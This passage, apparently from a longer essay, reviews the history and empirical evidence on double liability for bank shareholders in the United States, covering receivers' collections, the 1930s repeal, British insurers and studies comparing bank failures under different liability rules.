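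Holding companies posed a harder problem, because their own shareholders had limited liability. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944) concerned BancoKentucky, a company that the managers of two Louisville banks set up in July 1929. Shareholders of the National Bank of Kentucky swapped their bank shares for BancoKentucky shares, which the certificates described as "non-assessable". The bank failed in November 1930. The Comptroller levied $4 million on the bank's shareholders, and BancoKentucky, which owned nearly all the shares, paid about $90,000.

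The lower courts found that BancoKentucky's founders had acted in good faith. The Supreme Court accepted this but still made the company's shareholders pay the rest in proportion to their holdings, including those who had bought their shares for cash and had never owned shares in the bank. BancoKentucky's main assets were shares in other banks, which also carried double liability, so it was likely to be short of money when depositors needed it. The Court noted that some holding companies had avoided this problem by keeping cash or marketable securities to cover possible assessments, a reserve that worked much like a bond.

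The receiver took thirteen years to win the argument. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court was still considering whether he had sued BancoKentucky shareholders in Ohio and Pennsylvania too late.

### What receivers collected

The Comptroller's office published cumulative results in 1939 for 2,973 receiverships, which Tufts and Tufts use for their totals. Receivers levied $181 million on shareholders and collected $95 million, or 52%. Creditors, chiefly depositors, had proved claims of $942.9 million and received $593.3 million, of which assessments supplied 16%. If every dollar collected reached them, double liability raised their recovery from about 53 cents on the dollar to 63. (Mitchener and Richardson cite a lower total of $68.4 million from the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller. Their count ends in 1934, when many receiverships from the Depression were presumably unfinished.)

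Even if shareholders had paid their assessments in full, the additional $86 million would have raised creditors' recovery to only about 72 cents on the dollar. An assessment could not exceed the par value of the shares, and many of these banks had lost far more than that. At 1,140 of the 2,699 failed banks that Tufts and Tufts examined individually, the assets that examiners classed as worthless exceeded the bank's capital.

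Results also varied widely from bank to bank, as the table shows for the 2,537 failed banks whose shareholders faced an assessment. Each row ranks the banks separately, so a bank at the 10th percentile in one row may not be at the 10th percentile in the other.

| Percentile of failed banks | 10th | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the assessment collected | 17.8% | 32.8% | 52.0% | 71.1% | 85.3% |
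| Assessments as a share of all money raised | 3.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 27.6% |

Geography accounts for some of this. Receivers collected 85% of what they levied in Delaware and 75% in Massachusetts, but 25% in Nevada and 16% in the District of Columbia. They generally did worse west of the Mississippi, perhaps because shareholders there had their wealth in the same farms and businesses whose failure had ruined their banks.

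These figures measure compensation, for which double liability was useful but unreliable. If 52% were collected, the $60 million of added shareholder liability in the earlier example would provide about $31 million towards a billion-dollar harm.

Receivers' records cannot by themselves show whether double liability deterred risky banking, because they cover only banks that failed. If fear of an assessment made some owners lend more carefully, or close a weak bank while it could still pay all its creditors, those banks would not appear in the records.

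The collection rate is also a poor guide to what the owners of failed banks had feared. A banker with all his money in the bank and his house had a very strong reason to be careful, yet he might pay only 20% of his assessment because he had nothing else left. A widow with three inherited shares and savings elsewhere might pay in full without ever having influenced a loan. A low rate might also mean that shareholders had hidden their money and never expected to pay, and the totals do not distinguish them from shareholders who were ruined. Detecting deterrence requires comparing banks under different rules, including banks that survived.

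### Why Congress gave it up

Congress ended double liability for national banks in stages. The Banking Act of 1933 let them issue new shares without it. The Banking Act of 1935 let them remove it from existing shares from 1 July 1937 if they gave six months' notice. Newspapers reported that most prominent national banks did so on the first possible day, according to Mitchener and Richardson. In 1953 Congress told the Comptroller to give notice on behalf of any national bank that had not yet given it. Thirty-five states also released the shareholders of state-chartered banks, though at least 15 did so only for banks that joined the new federal deposit insurance scheme.

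Other protections replaced double liability. Besides creating deposit insurance, Congress doubled the minimum capital for new national banks. It also made every national bank retain a tenth of its net earnings until its surplus, the capital it held above the par value of its shares, equalled its common stock. The Comptroller had proposed building up surplus this way to replace the claim on shareholders that creditors would lose. A receiver could use the surplus without having to sue anyone, but it would grow only as fast as the bank earned profits.

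Mitchener and Richardson describe a growing class of shareholders who were not insiders at their banks. Many had bought shares in the boom of the 1920s or inherited them from relatives once connected with the bank. They could not monitor the bank's lending, and in the Depression they received assessments when they were already in financial trouble.

People at the time also objected that the threat of assessments was depressing bank share prices just when policymakers wanted investors to put new money into banks. The order of the repeal fits this explanation. Congress first freed new shares, which helped banks raise capital, and left existing shareholders liable for four more years. If Congress had mainly wanted to relieve passive shareholders, it might have freed existing shares first, although freeing them immediately would have removed security that depositors were relying on.

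In a 1957 account summarised by Mitchener and Richardson, Vincens argued that double liability had failed depositors. By his figures, collections from national bank shareholders never exceeded 49.8% of assessments. Macey and Miller reject that verdict. Tufts and Tufts arrive at nearly the same figure but judge the policy favourably, so the number itself is hardly in dispute. Vincens is more persuasive about timing. Shareholders can often pay when banks fail one at a time, but in a general collapse they lose their other wealth along with their bank shares, so the guarantee is worth less just as more depositors need it.

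### Owners who scattered

Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, argue that extended liability lasted so long because it suited both shareholders and creditors, and that it stopped doing so in the 1930s. Their explanation rests on who owned the shares. If a few wealthy people own a bank, depositors can find out whether those people could pay, and the owners have good reason to watch the managers. Before the Civil War, double liability did go with ownership of this kind. In Bodenhorn's sample of 610 banks, the five largest shareholders held 62% of the shares on average under double liability and 28% under limited liability. (Those averages compare different states and periods, so they do not prove that the rule caused the difference.)

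That pattern broke down at large banks in the late 1920s. A 1927 law removed the $100 minimum on the par value of national bank shares, which let banks split their stock into cheaper shares. Kane and Wilson (1998), in *A Contracting-Theory Interpretation of the Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance*, followed 51 New York City banks and found that 28 of them split their shares, 24 of those in 1929. Small investors bought in, and after a split the shares tended to do worse than the market. Kane and Wilson attribute this partly to insiders selling on bad news, which they call a "silent run" by large shareholders that came before the visible run by depositors.

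Once the large owners had sold, depositors relied on a guarantee from thousands of shareholders whose wealth they could not check, and fewer of those shareholders had reason to supervise the managers. Kane and Wilson think this is why large banks stopped resisting deposit insurance. In the week President Roosevelt signed the 1933 Act, the share prices of large national banks in New York rose about 17% after allowing for market movements. Large state banks gained about 9%, and small banks showed no clear gain. The increase was greater at banks whose ownership had spread more widely.

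The price evidence is suggestive at best. The same Act created deposit insurance, limited the interest banks could pay and separated commercial from investment banking, any of which could have moved prices. Kane and Wilson try to isolate the effect of double liability by comparing large national banks with large state banks, since the Act directly removed it only for national banks. The gap is about 8 percentage points and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Their evidence that ownership scattered is stronger, and it matters for any modern version of the rule because double liability did not keep large owners in place. Once the law made small shares possible, large owners sold while they could still find buyers.

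Deposit insurance is the other main possible explanation for the end of double liability. Once a federal fund would repay them, depositors had little reason to care whether shareholders could. This explains why depositors stopped demanding double liability better than it explains why the government gave it up. The fund could have taken over depositors' claims and collected from shareholders, so that the owners still bore some of the loss.

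Macey and Miller regard the repeal as a mistake. They found that creditors of failed banks recovered more under double liability than under limited liability, and the Comptroller's records support this finding. The need for new capital was a good reason to exempt new shares in 1933, but a weaker reason to release the old ones in 1935, when the government had just taken on the risk of repaying depositors. Recovery rates don't show whether the repeal also made banks more reckless.

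### The British comparison

British firms largely gave up shareholder liability by choice. Turner (2024), in *Why did shareholder liability disappear?*, summarises a study of insurance companies, which often let investors pay only part of a share's price up front. The company, or its creditors if it went bankrupt, could demand the rest later, known as uncalled capital. In 1880, 97% of British insurers had uncalled capital, and the average shareholder could be asked for another £5.67 for every £1 invested. By 1930 this extra liability had fallen to £1.39, and by 1975 no insurer had any.

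A government safety net cannot explain this, because Parliament did not guarantee insurance policies until 1975. Most shareholders could also have paid what they were liable for. *Why did shareholder liability disappear?* (Bogle, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, examines the estates of 562 people who died owning shares in the North British and Mercantile Insurance Company. Shareholders could be required to pay up to £18.75 per share. The median estate was worth £15,805, with 2.9% of it in the company's shares, and only 6.6% of the estates were too small to pay the maximum.

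American receivers, by contrast, collected about half. But they were collecting after a bank had collapsed, often during a depression, whereas the British figures show what shareholders of a solvent company could have paid in ordinary times. British directors also had reason to vet new shareholders, because the directors usually held large stakes themselves.

Turner concludes that insurers grew large enough not to need the guarantee. Investors demanded higher returns on shares that carried liability, so companies wanted to drop it, but they feared alarming their policyholders. Mergers solved the problem by creating large, diversified companies that looked safe without it. Bogle and colleagues find that 83% of the removals between 1900 and 1930 coincided with a merger. Turner suggests that size also explains why British banks finally ended shareholder liability, which the LSE dates to the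 mid-1950s. American law restricted branches and kept most banks too small to do the same, so he suspects that deposit insurance made the guarantee unnecessary there.

British insurers kept the guarantee for as long as it reassured customers, who could take their business elsewhere. People who have no contract with a firm, like many of the blackout victims in the earlier example, cannot pressure it in this way.

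## Comparisons of banks with and without double liability

Senator Sherman wanted double liability to "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations". To find out whether it did, economists have compared banks that had double liability with banks that did not. They could do this in the United States because all national banks had double liability, while a minority of states still gave their own banks limited liability when the Depression began.

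States with double liability also differed from those without it in other ways, including the size of their banks. New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had double liability and some of the country's largest banks, and large banks failed less often in the Depression. A comparison that did not adjust for bank size might therefore overstate the effect of double liability.

The two most careful comparisons disagree. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, find that banks with limited liability got into trouble considerably more often during the Depression than those with double liability. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, find no evidence that double liability made banks more cautious before the crash, and argue that it made depositors less watchful.

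### Neighbouring states in the Depression

Aldunate and colleagues first paired single-liability states with neighbouring double-liability states in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks treated struggling banks very differently. They also required national banks in the two states to have similar failure rates. National banks followed the same rules everywhere, so their failures indicate how hard the Depression hit each state. This produced eight pairs from twelve states, some of which straddle two districts. Alabama, Connecticut, Missouri, New Jersey, Tennessee and Virginia had single liability. Georgia, Kentucky, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania had double liability.

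The authors then matched banks by size. For each single-liability bank, they kept the state banks across the border whose assets were within 25% of its own, or within $25,000 if that allowed a wider range. They dropped any single-liability bank without a match. Before matching, the average state bank in the double-liability states was four times as large as in the single-liability states. Once they had matched the banks and given each pair of states equal weight, the median banks in the two groups were almost the same size. About 4,200 state banks remained.

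The study followed these banks from the end of 1928 to February 1933, just before President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. It counted a bank as distressed if it closed permanently, closed temporarily, sold itself to another bank or raised new capital to replace losses. Takeovers were usually a sign of distress during the Depression. In 84% of the takeovers with usable records, the combined bank wrote down its paid-in capital. Assuming the buyers had no losses of their own, the median acquired bank had lost all its capital.

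| Outcome by February 1933 | Difference under limited liability | Relative to double-liability banks |
|---|---|---|
| Any distress | +8.4 percentage points | 29% higher |
| Closed permanently | +3.1 points | 20% higher |
| Taken over | +5.9 points | 69% higher |
| Closed temporarily | −0.9 points | 27% lower |
| Raised capital to replace losses | +0.7 points | 33% higher |

Just under 29% of the double-liability banks got into trouble, compared with 37% of the single-liability banks. If the liability rule made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Distress was more common under single liability in all eight pairs. Only temporary closure was rarer among single-liability banks. It usually ended with shareholders putting in fresh money, which owners with single liability may have been less willing to do.

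National banks provided a further check. Suppose, using invented figures, that state banks in a single-liability state had 10 points more distress than those across the border, and that national banks there had 3 points more. Local conditions would then probably explain 3 of the 10 points, leaving 7 for the liability rule. With the real data, this adjustment raised the estimate from 8.4 points to 10 but made it less precise, and a gap of that size could arise by chance about 10% of the time. Aldunate and colleagues had already chosen states with similar national-bank failures, so they think the adjustment may mostly add noise. That is reasonable, but the more demanding version of their test still falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

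They also considered whether single-liability states simply regulated their banks badly. They read the state banking laws and scored each state on its capital requirements, lending restrictions, branching rules and quality of supervision, but found no consistent pattern. When they allowed for all these differences at once, the gap shrank to 6.3 points, though with only twelve states this calculation can't separate the influences very well.

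Another possibility is that reckless bankers chose state charters wherever those came with limited liability. But the gap was no smaller when the comparison included only banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter, although this check left only four of the eight pairs.

None of these states changed its rule after 1893, so the study cannot compare the same banks before and after a change, however good the matching. If Connecticut's state bankers had long been bolder than those in Massachusetts for some unrelated reason, and its national bankers had not, the difference would look like an effect of liability.

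### Money that arrives too late to save the bank

Double liability is unusually useful for studying incentives because shareholders pay the extra money only after the bank has failed. An ordinary capital requirement can reduce failures both by putting more of the owners' money at stake, which may lead them to take fewer risks, and by absorbing losses even if they don't.

A bank with $100 of loans and $10 of capital, all of it the par value of its shares, becomes insolvent if its loans lose more than $10. If the owners add another $10 of capital to support the same loans, the bank can survive a loss of up to $20, even if nobody behaves differently. Under double liability the owners can also lose $20, but a receiver collects the second $10 after the bank has closed, so a loss of more than $10 still makes the bank insolvent. If double-liability banks fail less often, the reason cannot be that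 the extra liability lets them absorb larger losses before failing.

Aldunate and colleagues therefore think that the people running the banks behaved differently under single and double liability. In 1928, however, the two groups of banks had about the same debt relative to their assets and about the same cash relative to their deposits. Aldunate and colleagues infer that the single-liability banks' extra risk lay in the quality of their loans, which could not be seen in the published figures.

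The comparisons cannot show when the banks took that risk. Single-liability banks may have made worse loans during the 1920s, or they may have started gambling after the Depression reduced their capital. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank have an incentive to gamble because they gain if a very risky investment succeeds and lose little more if it fails. Double liability weakens this incentive because the owners may still have to pay up to the par value of their shares if the bank fails.

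The reasons banks gave for closing fit this account. The additional permanent closures came mainly from overdue loans, and heavy withdrawals contributed only about 30% as much.

But the timing of the payment doesn't rule out a change in depositors' behaviour. Depositors who expect shareholders to cover part of their losses may be slower to withdraw, and a bank might survive for that reason alone.

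### Depositors who stop watching

Anderson and colleagues argue that before federal deposit insurance, depositors who heard bad news about their bank had good reason to withdraw their money, and bankers who feared this had good reason to avoid risky loans. Double liability increases what owners lose if the bank fails, but it also weakens this pressure from depositors.

The following figures, again invented, illustrate their model. A bank has $100 of deposits and $20 of its owners' capital, and it lends out all $120. The owners secretly choose between safe loans, which earn 8% with a probability of 98%, and risky loans, which earn 11% with a probability of 90%. Otherwise, either kind is worth nothing. Depositors who wait receive $107 if the bank survives, and those who leave early receive $100.

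Suppose depositors always wait. Under limited liability, the owners expect $22.15 from safe loans and $23.58 from risky ones, so they choose the risky loans, even though these return slightly less on average than the bank lends. If a failure costs the owners another $20, the expected returns fall to $21.75 and $21.58, so the owners choose the safe loans, which is the effect Sherman wanted.

Now suppose that depositors hear rumours about their bank. Under limited liability, leaving $100 in the bank is worth an average of $104.86 if the bank is safe and $96.30 if it is risky. A depositor therefore withdraws his $100 once he is more than 57% sure that the bank is gambling. Under double liability, the shareholders would pay depositors $20 after a failure, so he stays until he is about 76% sure.

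The fear of withdrawals also deters gambling, because a bank that has to repay everyone early must sell its loans at a loss. Double liability makes owners careful even without that fear if the bank has $20 of capital, but not if it has only $10, and so only $10 of extra liability. If the bank with $10 of capital can sell its loans early for 95% of their value, owners with limited liability will avoid the gamble only if it carries more than about a 22% chance of a run, compared with about 15% for owners with double liability. So if depositors would run on a gambling bank 25% of the time under limited liability but only 10% of the time under double liability, only the double-liability bank will gamble.

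The model therefore does not determine how double liability affects risk overall, but it predicts that, among equally risky banks, those with double liability will lose fewer deposits after bad news.

The study compared New York, where state banks had double liability, with New Jersey, where they had limited liability. It included only state banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System, which followed the same rules on capital, reserves and branches as national banks but kept their own state's liability rule. State and national banks still had different supervisors. To account for this, the study measured the gap between the two types of bank in New Jersey and subtracted the same gap in New York, where both types had double liability. It excluded New York City, Albany and Buffalo, whose banks were larger and did a different kind of business. This left 302 banks, of which only 58 had limited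 liability.

Between December 1925 and June 1929, banks with single and double liability did not differ significantly in the share of assets they held as cash or financed with capital. If anything, the single-liability banks held slightly more of both. The data also make a large effect in the other direction unlikely. At the edge of the 95% confidence range, single liability would lower the cash ratio by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely banks varied) and the capital ratio by about an eighth.

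The difference was clearer during the Depression. From December 1929 to December 1932, deposit outflows per half-year were 2.75 percentage points larger at single-liability banks than at double-liability banks. This was a large gap, since the median bank in the sample was losing 2.79% of its deposits every half-year. Over three years, it would leave a single-liability bank with about 15% fewer deposits than a similar bank with double liability. But without adjustments for each bank's county, size, age, cash and capital, the gap was smaller and could easily have been chance.

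Cuts in interest rates do not seem to explain the outflows from single-liability banks. In New Jersey, the average top rate at these banks fell from 3.99% to 3.49% between the end of 1929 and the end of 1931, while at national banks it fell from 2.54% to 1.50%. The single-liability banks lost more deposits even though they paid higher rates. Anderson and colleagues interpret the higher rate as compensation for the lack of a guarantee from shareholders. This part of the evidence is weaker, because they had interest rates only for New Jersey and could not subtract the usual gap between state and national banks.

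In 2018 Anderson, Barth and Choi concluded that double liability "may not have effectively resolved" the conflict between owners and depositors. Their later revision, *Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Moral Hazard?*, states that double liability "failed to resolve the agency problem effectively". The main estimates are the same in both versions and better support the earlier wording.

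### Why the deposits left

Aldunate and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that depositors were leaving weaker banks. Their figures are consistent with this. Among banks that survived until February 1933, those with double liability had lost about 33% of their deposits, and those with limited liability had lost 4.5 percentage points more, a difference that is not statistically significant. If banks with limited liability had made worse loans, their depositors did not need to be unusually vigilant to leave.

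Anderson and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing banks with similar cash and capital, but banks' accounts were a poor guide to their health. According to Aldunate and colleagues, the double-liability state banks wrote down only about 3% of their capital on average during the first years of the Depression, when more than a quarter of them got into trouble. Two banks could report the same capital but hold loans of very different quality, and people in a small town may well have known which bank's loans were better. Deposit figures also leave out the worst cases, because closed banks no longer report any.

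Both explanations could be partly right. Depositors might have left single-liability banks sooner both because nobody else would cover their losses and because those banks really were in worse shape. The withdrawals may also have caused some of the extra failures. Aldunate and colleagues doubt that runs explain much, because most of the gap in distress consists of takeovers, and a sudden run is more likely to shut a bank than to leave it time to find a buyer. That argument applies less to a slow loss of deposits, which could push a bank into a sale without a run.

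Aldunate and colleagues found that banks with double liability got into trouble less often. This result would hold even if the rule made depositors less watchful, because the estimate already includes any harm from their complacency. Anderson and colleagues make a good case that depositors reacted to the rule, but ratios of cash and capital cannot show whether this outweighed the owners' extra caution. The two studies largely agree on the balance sheets, since neither finds a clear difference in cash or capital before the crash.

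The depositor effect would be weaker for a company like the electricity firm in the earlier example, because households that might lose power have no deposits to withdraw.

### Why other studies disagree

Earlier studies support almost every position. Esty (1998) and Calomiris and Wilson (2004) studied how much the returns on banks' assets fluctuated, and Grossman (2001) compared failures across states. Mitchener and Richardson examined leverage (a bank's assets per dollar of its owners' capital), as did Bodenhorn for the period before the Civil War and Grodecka and Kotidis (2016) for Canada. The descriptions of these studies, except Mitchener and Richardson's and Bodenhorn's, follow the summaries by Aldunate and colleagues.

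| Study | Banks compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esty | 84 listed state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri, early 20th century | Volatility of returns on assets and shares | Higher under limited liability |
| Grossman | State-level data, 1892–1930 | Failures | Under limited liability, more in normal times but fewer in crises |
| Calomiris and Wilson | About 40 listed New York City banks, 1929–1933 | Volatility of returns on assets | Lower under limited liability |
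| Mitchener and Richardson | State-level data, 1910–1955 | Leverage | Higher under limited liability |
| Bodenhorn | New York against New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1845–1850 | Leverage | Rose by about 10% after New York adopted double liability |
| Grodecka and Kotidis | Canadian banks | Leverage | No higher under limited liability |

Leverage is the most confusing of these measures, because double liability can raise it without making depositors less safe. Shareholders' extra liability supports the bank but does not appear in its accounts. In Bodenhorn's notation, *ρ* is the chance that shareholders will face a call for money and *α* is the fraction of the call they will pay, so each dollar of capital brings another *ρα* dollars of expected support. The bank can therefore increase its assets per dollar of capital by the fraction *ρα* while giving its creditors the same protection.

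Bodenhorn's figures suggest that banks did something like this. Between 1847 and 1850, average leverage rose from 2.43 to 2.84 in New York, but only from 2.44 to 2.56 in New Jersey. An increase of about 10% in New York relative to New Jersey implies that creditors valued each dollar they could claim from shareholders at roughly ten cents. When Bodenhorn allows for differences between towns, the estimate falls by about two-fifths and becomes too imprecise to rely on. As expected, the average discount on notes from Pennsylvania's country banks also fell, from 0.82% to 0.66%, after the state made shareholders doubly liable for notes in 1850.

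Mitchener and Richardson find the opposite for leverage in a later period. Using national banks in the same state as a control, they estimate that double liability lowered state banks' leverage by about 0.5, when the national average in the 1920s was around 7. They also estimate that double liability left banks with more capital behind their loans, so that the average bank could lose about 20.8% of its loans before becoming insolvent, compared with 19.2% without it.

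Mitchener and Richardson attribute their disagreement with Calomiris and Wilson to how banks competed for deposits. In Calomiris and Wilson's model, all banks pay the same interest, so a bank attracts deposits by being safe, and double liability lets it attract more deposits per dollar of capital. Mitchener and Richardson point out that for much of the period a bank could instead offer a higher rate. They think New York City's banks did behave as the model predicts once the laws of 1933 and 1935 banned interest on deposits that customers could withdraw on demand.

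The results also depend on statistical choices. A 2007 study by Grossman linked double liability to banks' cash holdings but not to their leverage, whereas Mitchener and Richardson found a link to leverage but not to cash. When they applied Grossman's methods to their own data, they largely reproduced his results. They object to his transformation of the ratios, partly on the ground that it is not monotonic. This is a mistake, because for any ratio between zero and one, the transformed value always rises with the original. They make a sounder point about the whole literature when they warn that one can "pick samples (particular years or states) that generate almost any result".

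Volatility of asset returns measures risk-taking more directly, but estimating it requires share prices, which restricts the samples to a few dozen listed banks. Volatility also falls when frightened depositors force a bank to sell its risky loans, whatever its owners wanted. This could help explain why Calomiris and Wilson, who studied New York City during the Depression, found the reverse of what Esty found in an earlier and mostly calmer period.

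Studies disagree about whether banks with double liability failed less often in crises. Grossman found that limited liability was associated with fewer failures in crises, especially in 1930. Goodspeed (2019), whose work Aldunate and colleagues also summarise, found that single-liability banks were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837, with no significant difference in ordinary years. Either pattern is possible in theory. A general collapse can ruin careful banks along with careless ones, which would hide the effect of double liability, but it also leaves some banks nearly insolvent, and their owners are the most tempted to gamble.

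Differences in method probably account for more of the conflict over the Depression. Grossman used state-level data, which make it impossible to match individual banks by size, and his data stopped in 1930, before the worst of the failures. A 2005 study by Mitchener covered counties from 1929 to 1933 and found no significant link between shareholder liability and bank suspensions. But a count of suspensions would miss takeovers, which made up most of the gap that Aldunate and colleagues found.

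Mitchener and Richardson's data also provide evidence on whether repealing double liability made banks more reckless. In the two decades after 1933, leverage averaged about 9 in states that still had double liability and about 12 where banks could opt out of it. The gap narrows after they allow for local conditions, and the remaining effect depends on what replaced double liability. Leverage rose by about 0.5 where banks that gave up double liability had to join federal deposit insurance, and fell by about 0.5 where they had to build up more capital. The two effects roughly cancelled out in states that required both.

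### How much double liability probably achieved

Double liability probably made banks less likely to fail. The study by Aldunate and colleagues deserves the most weight because it measures failures directly, compares similar banks in neighbouring places and covers about fourteen times as many banks as the study by Anderson and colleagues. Studies of leverage do little to contradict it, since a bank can have more debt and still make safer loans.

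The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimates are based on differences between twelve states and range from about 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. Later versions have not resolved the disagreement. The LSE still lists the study by Aldunate and colleagues as a working paper, and the latest version of the study by Anderson and colleagues in a library catalogue is a 2020 working paper.

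Even if the central estimate is right, double liability would have spared fewer than a quarter of the single-liability banks that got into trouble. Nearly three in ten double-liability banks still got into trouble. The rule made bad loans more costly to the owners, but it could not prevent a collapse in farm prices.

Banks under the two rules looked alike on paper in 1928, so the extra caution under double liability presumably lay in decisions that depositors and regulators could not easily see, such as whether to lend to a doubtful borrower. This may be the most relevant finding for automation, because the quality of human oversight is also hard to see from outside. A charge that depends on the outcome can influence such decisions without anyone having to inspect them, as long as it affects the people who make them.

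In the 1920s, bank managers and directors typically owned large stakes in their banks, so under double liability they could face a heavy assessment if the bank failed. Aldunate and colleagues suspect that this accounts for most of the effect of double liability, but they did not compare banks by how much their managers owned.

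## Bank managers with more or less of their own wealth at risk

If double liability worked by influencing the people who ran the banks, bankers who stood to lose more of their own money to a receiver should have taken fewer risks than others under the same banking law. Changes in marriage law make it possible to test this. Under the common law, a woman's property passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it. From the 1840s, the New England states passed married women's property acts, which let women who married after the change keep their property separate. If a banker married under the new law and his bank later failed, the receiver could pursue his wealth but not his wife's.

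In an invented example, a bank president owns shares with a par value of $40,000. Outside the bank, he has $15,000 and his wife has $35,000. A full assessment would take $40,000 of the couple's $50,000 if they had married before the act, but only $15,000 if they had married after it. American bond sellers today make owners' spouses sign too, so that the spouses' wealth is also at risk.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used these laws to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. The banks' presidents owned a large part of the shares, which carried double liability. Men who married under the new laws tended to be younger, and young bankers may take more risks whatever the law, so the study adjusted for each president's age, his age at first marriage and the state he lived in. Men who matched on all three could still be in different legal positions, because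 the states passed their acts in different years and some widowers remarried after an act.

Banks whose presidents had married after an act had more debt relative to their capital. They made more risky and fraudulent loans and were slower to admit losses, for example by renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that followed the Panic of 1873 and lasted until 1878. The differences were largest among presidents with rich wives, because the law protected more of their wealth. It is hard to see why the differences would depend on the wives' wealth if they arose only because younger bankers were bolder.

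This is better evidence about managers than a comparison of states. Aldunate and colleagues found 29% more distress among banks with limited liability, but the rule they studied changed what every shareholder could lose. In New England, the date of a president's marriage changed only what his own household could lose, and the other shareholders remained liable either way. The evidence from widowers is the weakest part of the design. Koudijs and colleagues reasonably treat the death of a first wife as chance, but a widower chose whether to remarry and whom. The banks also had no deposit insurance and were too small for their presidents to expect a rescue. Managers who do expect one might respond less to having their own wealth at risk.

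Protecting bankers' wealth might still have been worthwhile if it had encouraged them to finance good but risky projects. The study tested this by examining which of about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, an expensive new technology. Manufacturers in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but whether the local bank presidents had married before or after an act made no difference. Steam power is only one kind of investment, and some firms could presumably borrow elsewhere, but the extra risk does not seem to have brought much benefit.

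### Liability and share ownership

A manager who owns a tiny share of a bank can still have a lot of their own wealth at risk. TheMoneyIllusion's *Eugene White on banking* quotes an example from the economic historian Eugene White. The president of Merchants National Bank owned 196 of its 30,000 shares, less than 1%, but an assessment could have cost him $19,600, nearly twice his annual salary of $10,000. Six outside directors, who owned 343 shares between them, met twice a week to review the bank's loans.

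Shares and liability give a bank manager different motives, as the economist Sasha Indarte notes in comments on an early paper about Californian banks in the 1890s. Shares can rise when a manager takes risks, at least for a while, so a manager who owns many has reasons to gamble as well as reasons not to. Liability beyond the shares costs him money if the bank fails and gains him nothing if it prospers. The distinction bears on an objection from a reader of the blog, that Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers, had far more than two years' pay in its shares and it collapsed anyway.

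In the California paper, bank presidents held 15% to 18% of the shares. When a president's additional liability was one standard deviation higher, the share of unsecured loans was 13 percentage points lower. Indarte doubts that liability caused all of this difference. Cautious people may accept more liability at a bank that already controls its risks well, which would exaggerate the result. People who enjoy risk may also seek jobs with high liability, which would hide part of it. The New England study largely avoids both problems because it relies on wedding dates, which few men would have chosen with a bank assessment in mind. The second problem would still matter for any new law, because the people willing to take a job with heavy personal liability might be those least afraid of losing everything.

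*Corporate Governance and Risk Management at Unprotected Banks*, a study of national banks in the 1890s, finds that managers with large stakes in their banks drew higher salaries and borrowed more from those banks. Their banks also had fewer formal controls on management. Yet these banks aimed for a lower risk of default, and pursued it more by holding cash than by raising capital. These are correlations, but they suggest that an inspector who judged a bank by its committees and written procedures could have misjudged its safety.

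### Closing a bank before it failed

A manager who fears an assessment can lend more carefully, or he can persuade the owners to close the bank while it can still repay everyone. In this kind of voluntary liquidation, the owners pay the bank's creditors in full and divide whatever is left. They may lose much of their investment, but they avoid a further charge from a receiver.

According to Tufts and Tufts, the Comptroller's office granted 14,394 national bank charters in its first 72 years, and 5,907 of those banks (41%) went into voluntary liquidation. About half as many went to a receiver. White (2011), in *To Establish a More Effective Supervision of Banking*, interprets the voluntary closures as early exits by directors who saw profits falling and feared double liability. Managers often owned large stakes and knew the bank's condition better than anyone, so they had the motive and the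 information to close it in time.

But owners might close a solvent bank for many reasons. The town might be shrinking, or the president might want to retire. Some owners of national banks wanted to reopen under a state charter. White describes how states competed for banks by lowering capital and reserve requirements and loosening lending rules. Trust companies, which states also chartered, could combine banking with managing other people's property, a business closed to national banks at the time. In New York State, trust companies' assets grew from $396 million in 1897 to $1.4 billion in 1907, while national banks' assets only doubled.

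Mergers probably account for many more of the liquidations. By 1937 only 5,290 national banks still existed. Subtracting those and the 5,907 voluntary liquidations from the total number of charters leaves 3,197. Receivers took over nearly 3,000 banks, so only a few hundred charters remain to account for every merger in seven decades. When one bank bought another, the seller probably often went into voluntary liquidation as a formality. Some of those sellers will have been weak banks escaping an assessment, and others will just have received a good offer. The 5,907 liquidations are therefore an upper limit on early exits, and the true number may be much lower.

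White argues that closing early also became less attractive after the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, because a member bank in trouble could borrow from it and carry on in the hope of recovery. The shareholders were still doubly liable, but they could now postpone the assessment without closing the bank.

### Unlimited liability in California

California provides a better test, because its state banks had unlimited liability while national banks there had only double liability. The difference matters most when a bank is close to insolvency. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a bank could repay its depositors today and return $10,000 to its owners. If it carries on, it is equally likely to leave the owners with $70,000 or to fail owing $200,000 more than it has. The par value of its shares is $40,000, and the receiver can collect whatever the owners owe.

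| Owners' liability | Average result of carrying on | What pays them best |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | $35,000 gain | Carry on |
| Double | $15,000 gain | Carry on |
| Unlimited | $65,000 loss | Close and take $10,000 |

Keeping the bank open is a bad gamble for everyone collectively, but double liability does not stop the owners in this case because they can lose at most an extra $40,000. It would stop them only if the shares' total par value were above $50,000. Under unlimited liability, the owners would bear the whole shortfall, so they would close the bank.

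Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026), in *Choosing To Fail*, studied how bankers made this choice during and after the Panic of 1893. They traced the presidents of California's state banks in census records and took data on who owned national banks from examiners' reports. Among the state banks, the usual measures of financial health predicted forced closures but not voluntary ones. The president's liability, his personal wealth and the riskiness of the local economy did predict voluntary closures. At national banks, voluntary and forced closures looked more alike, and personal exposure mattered less.

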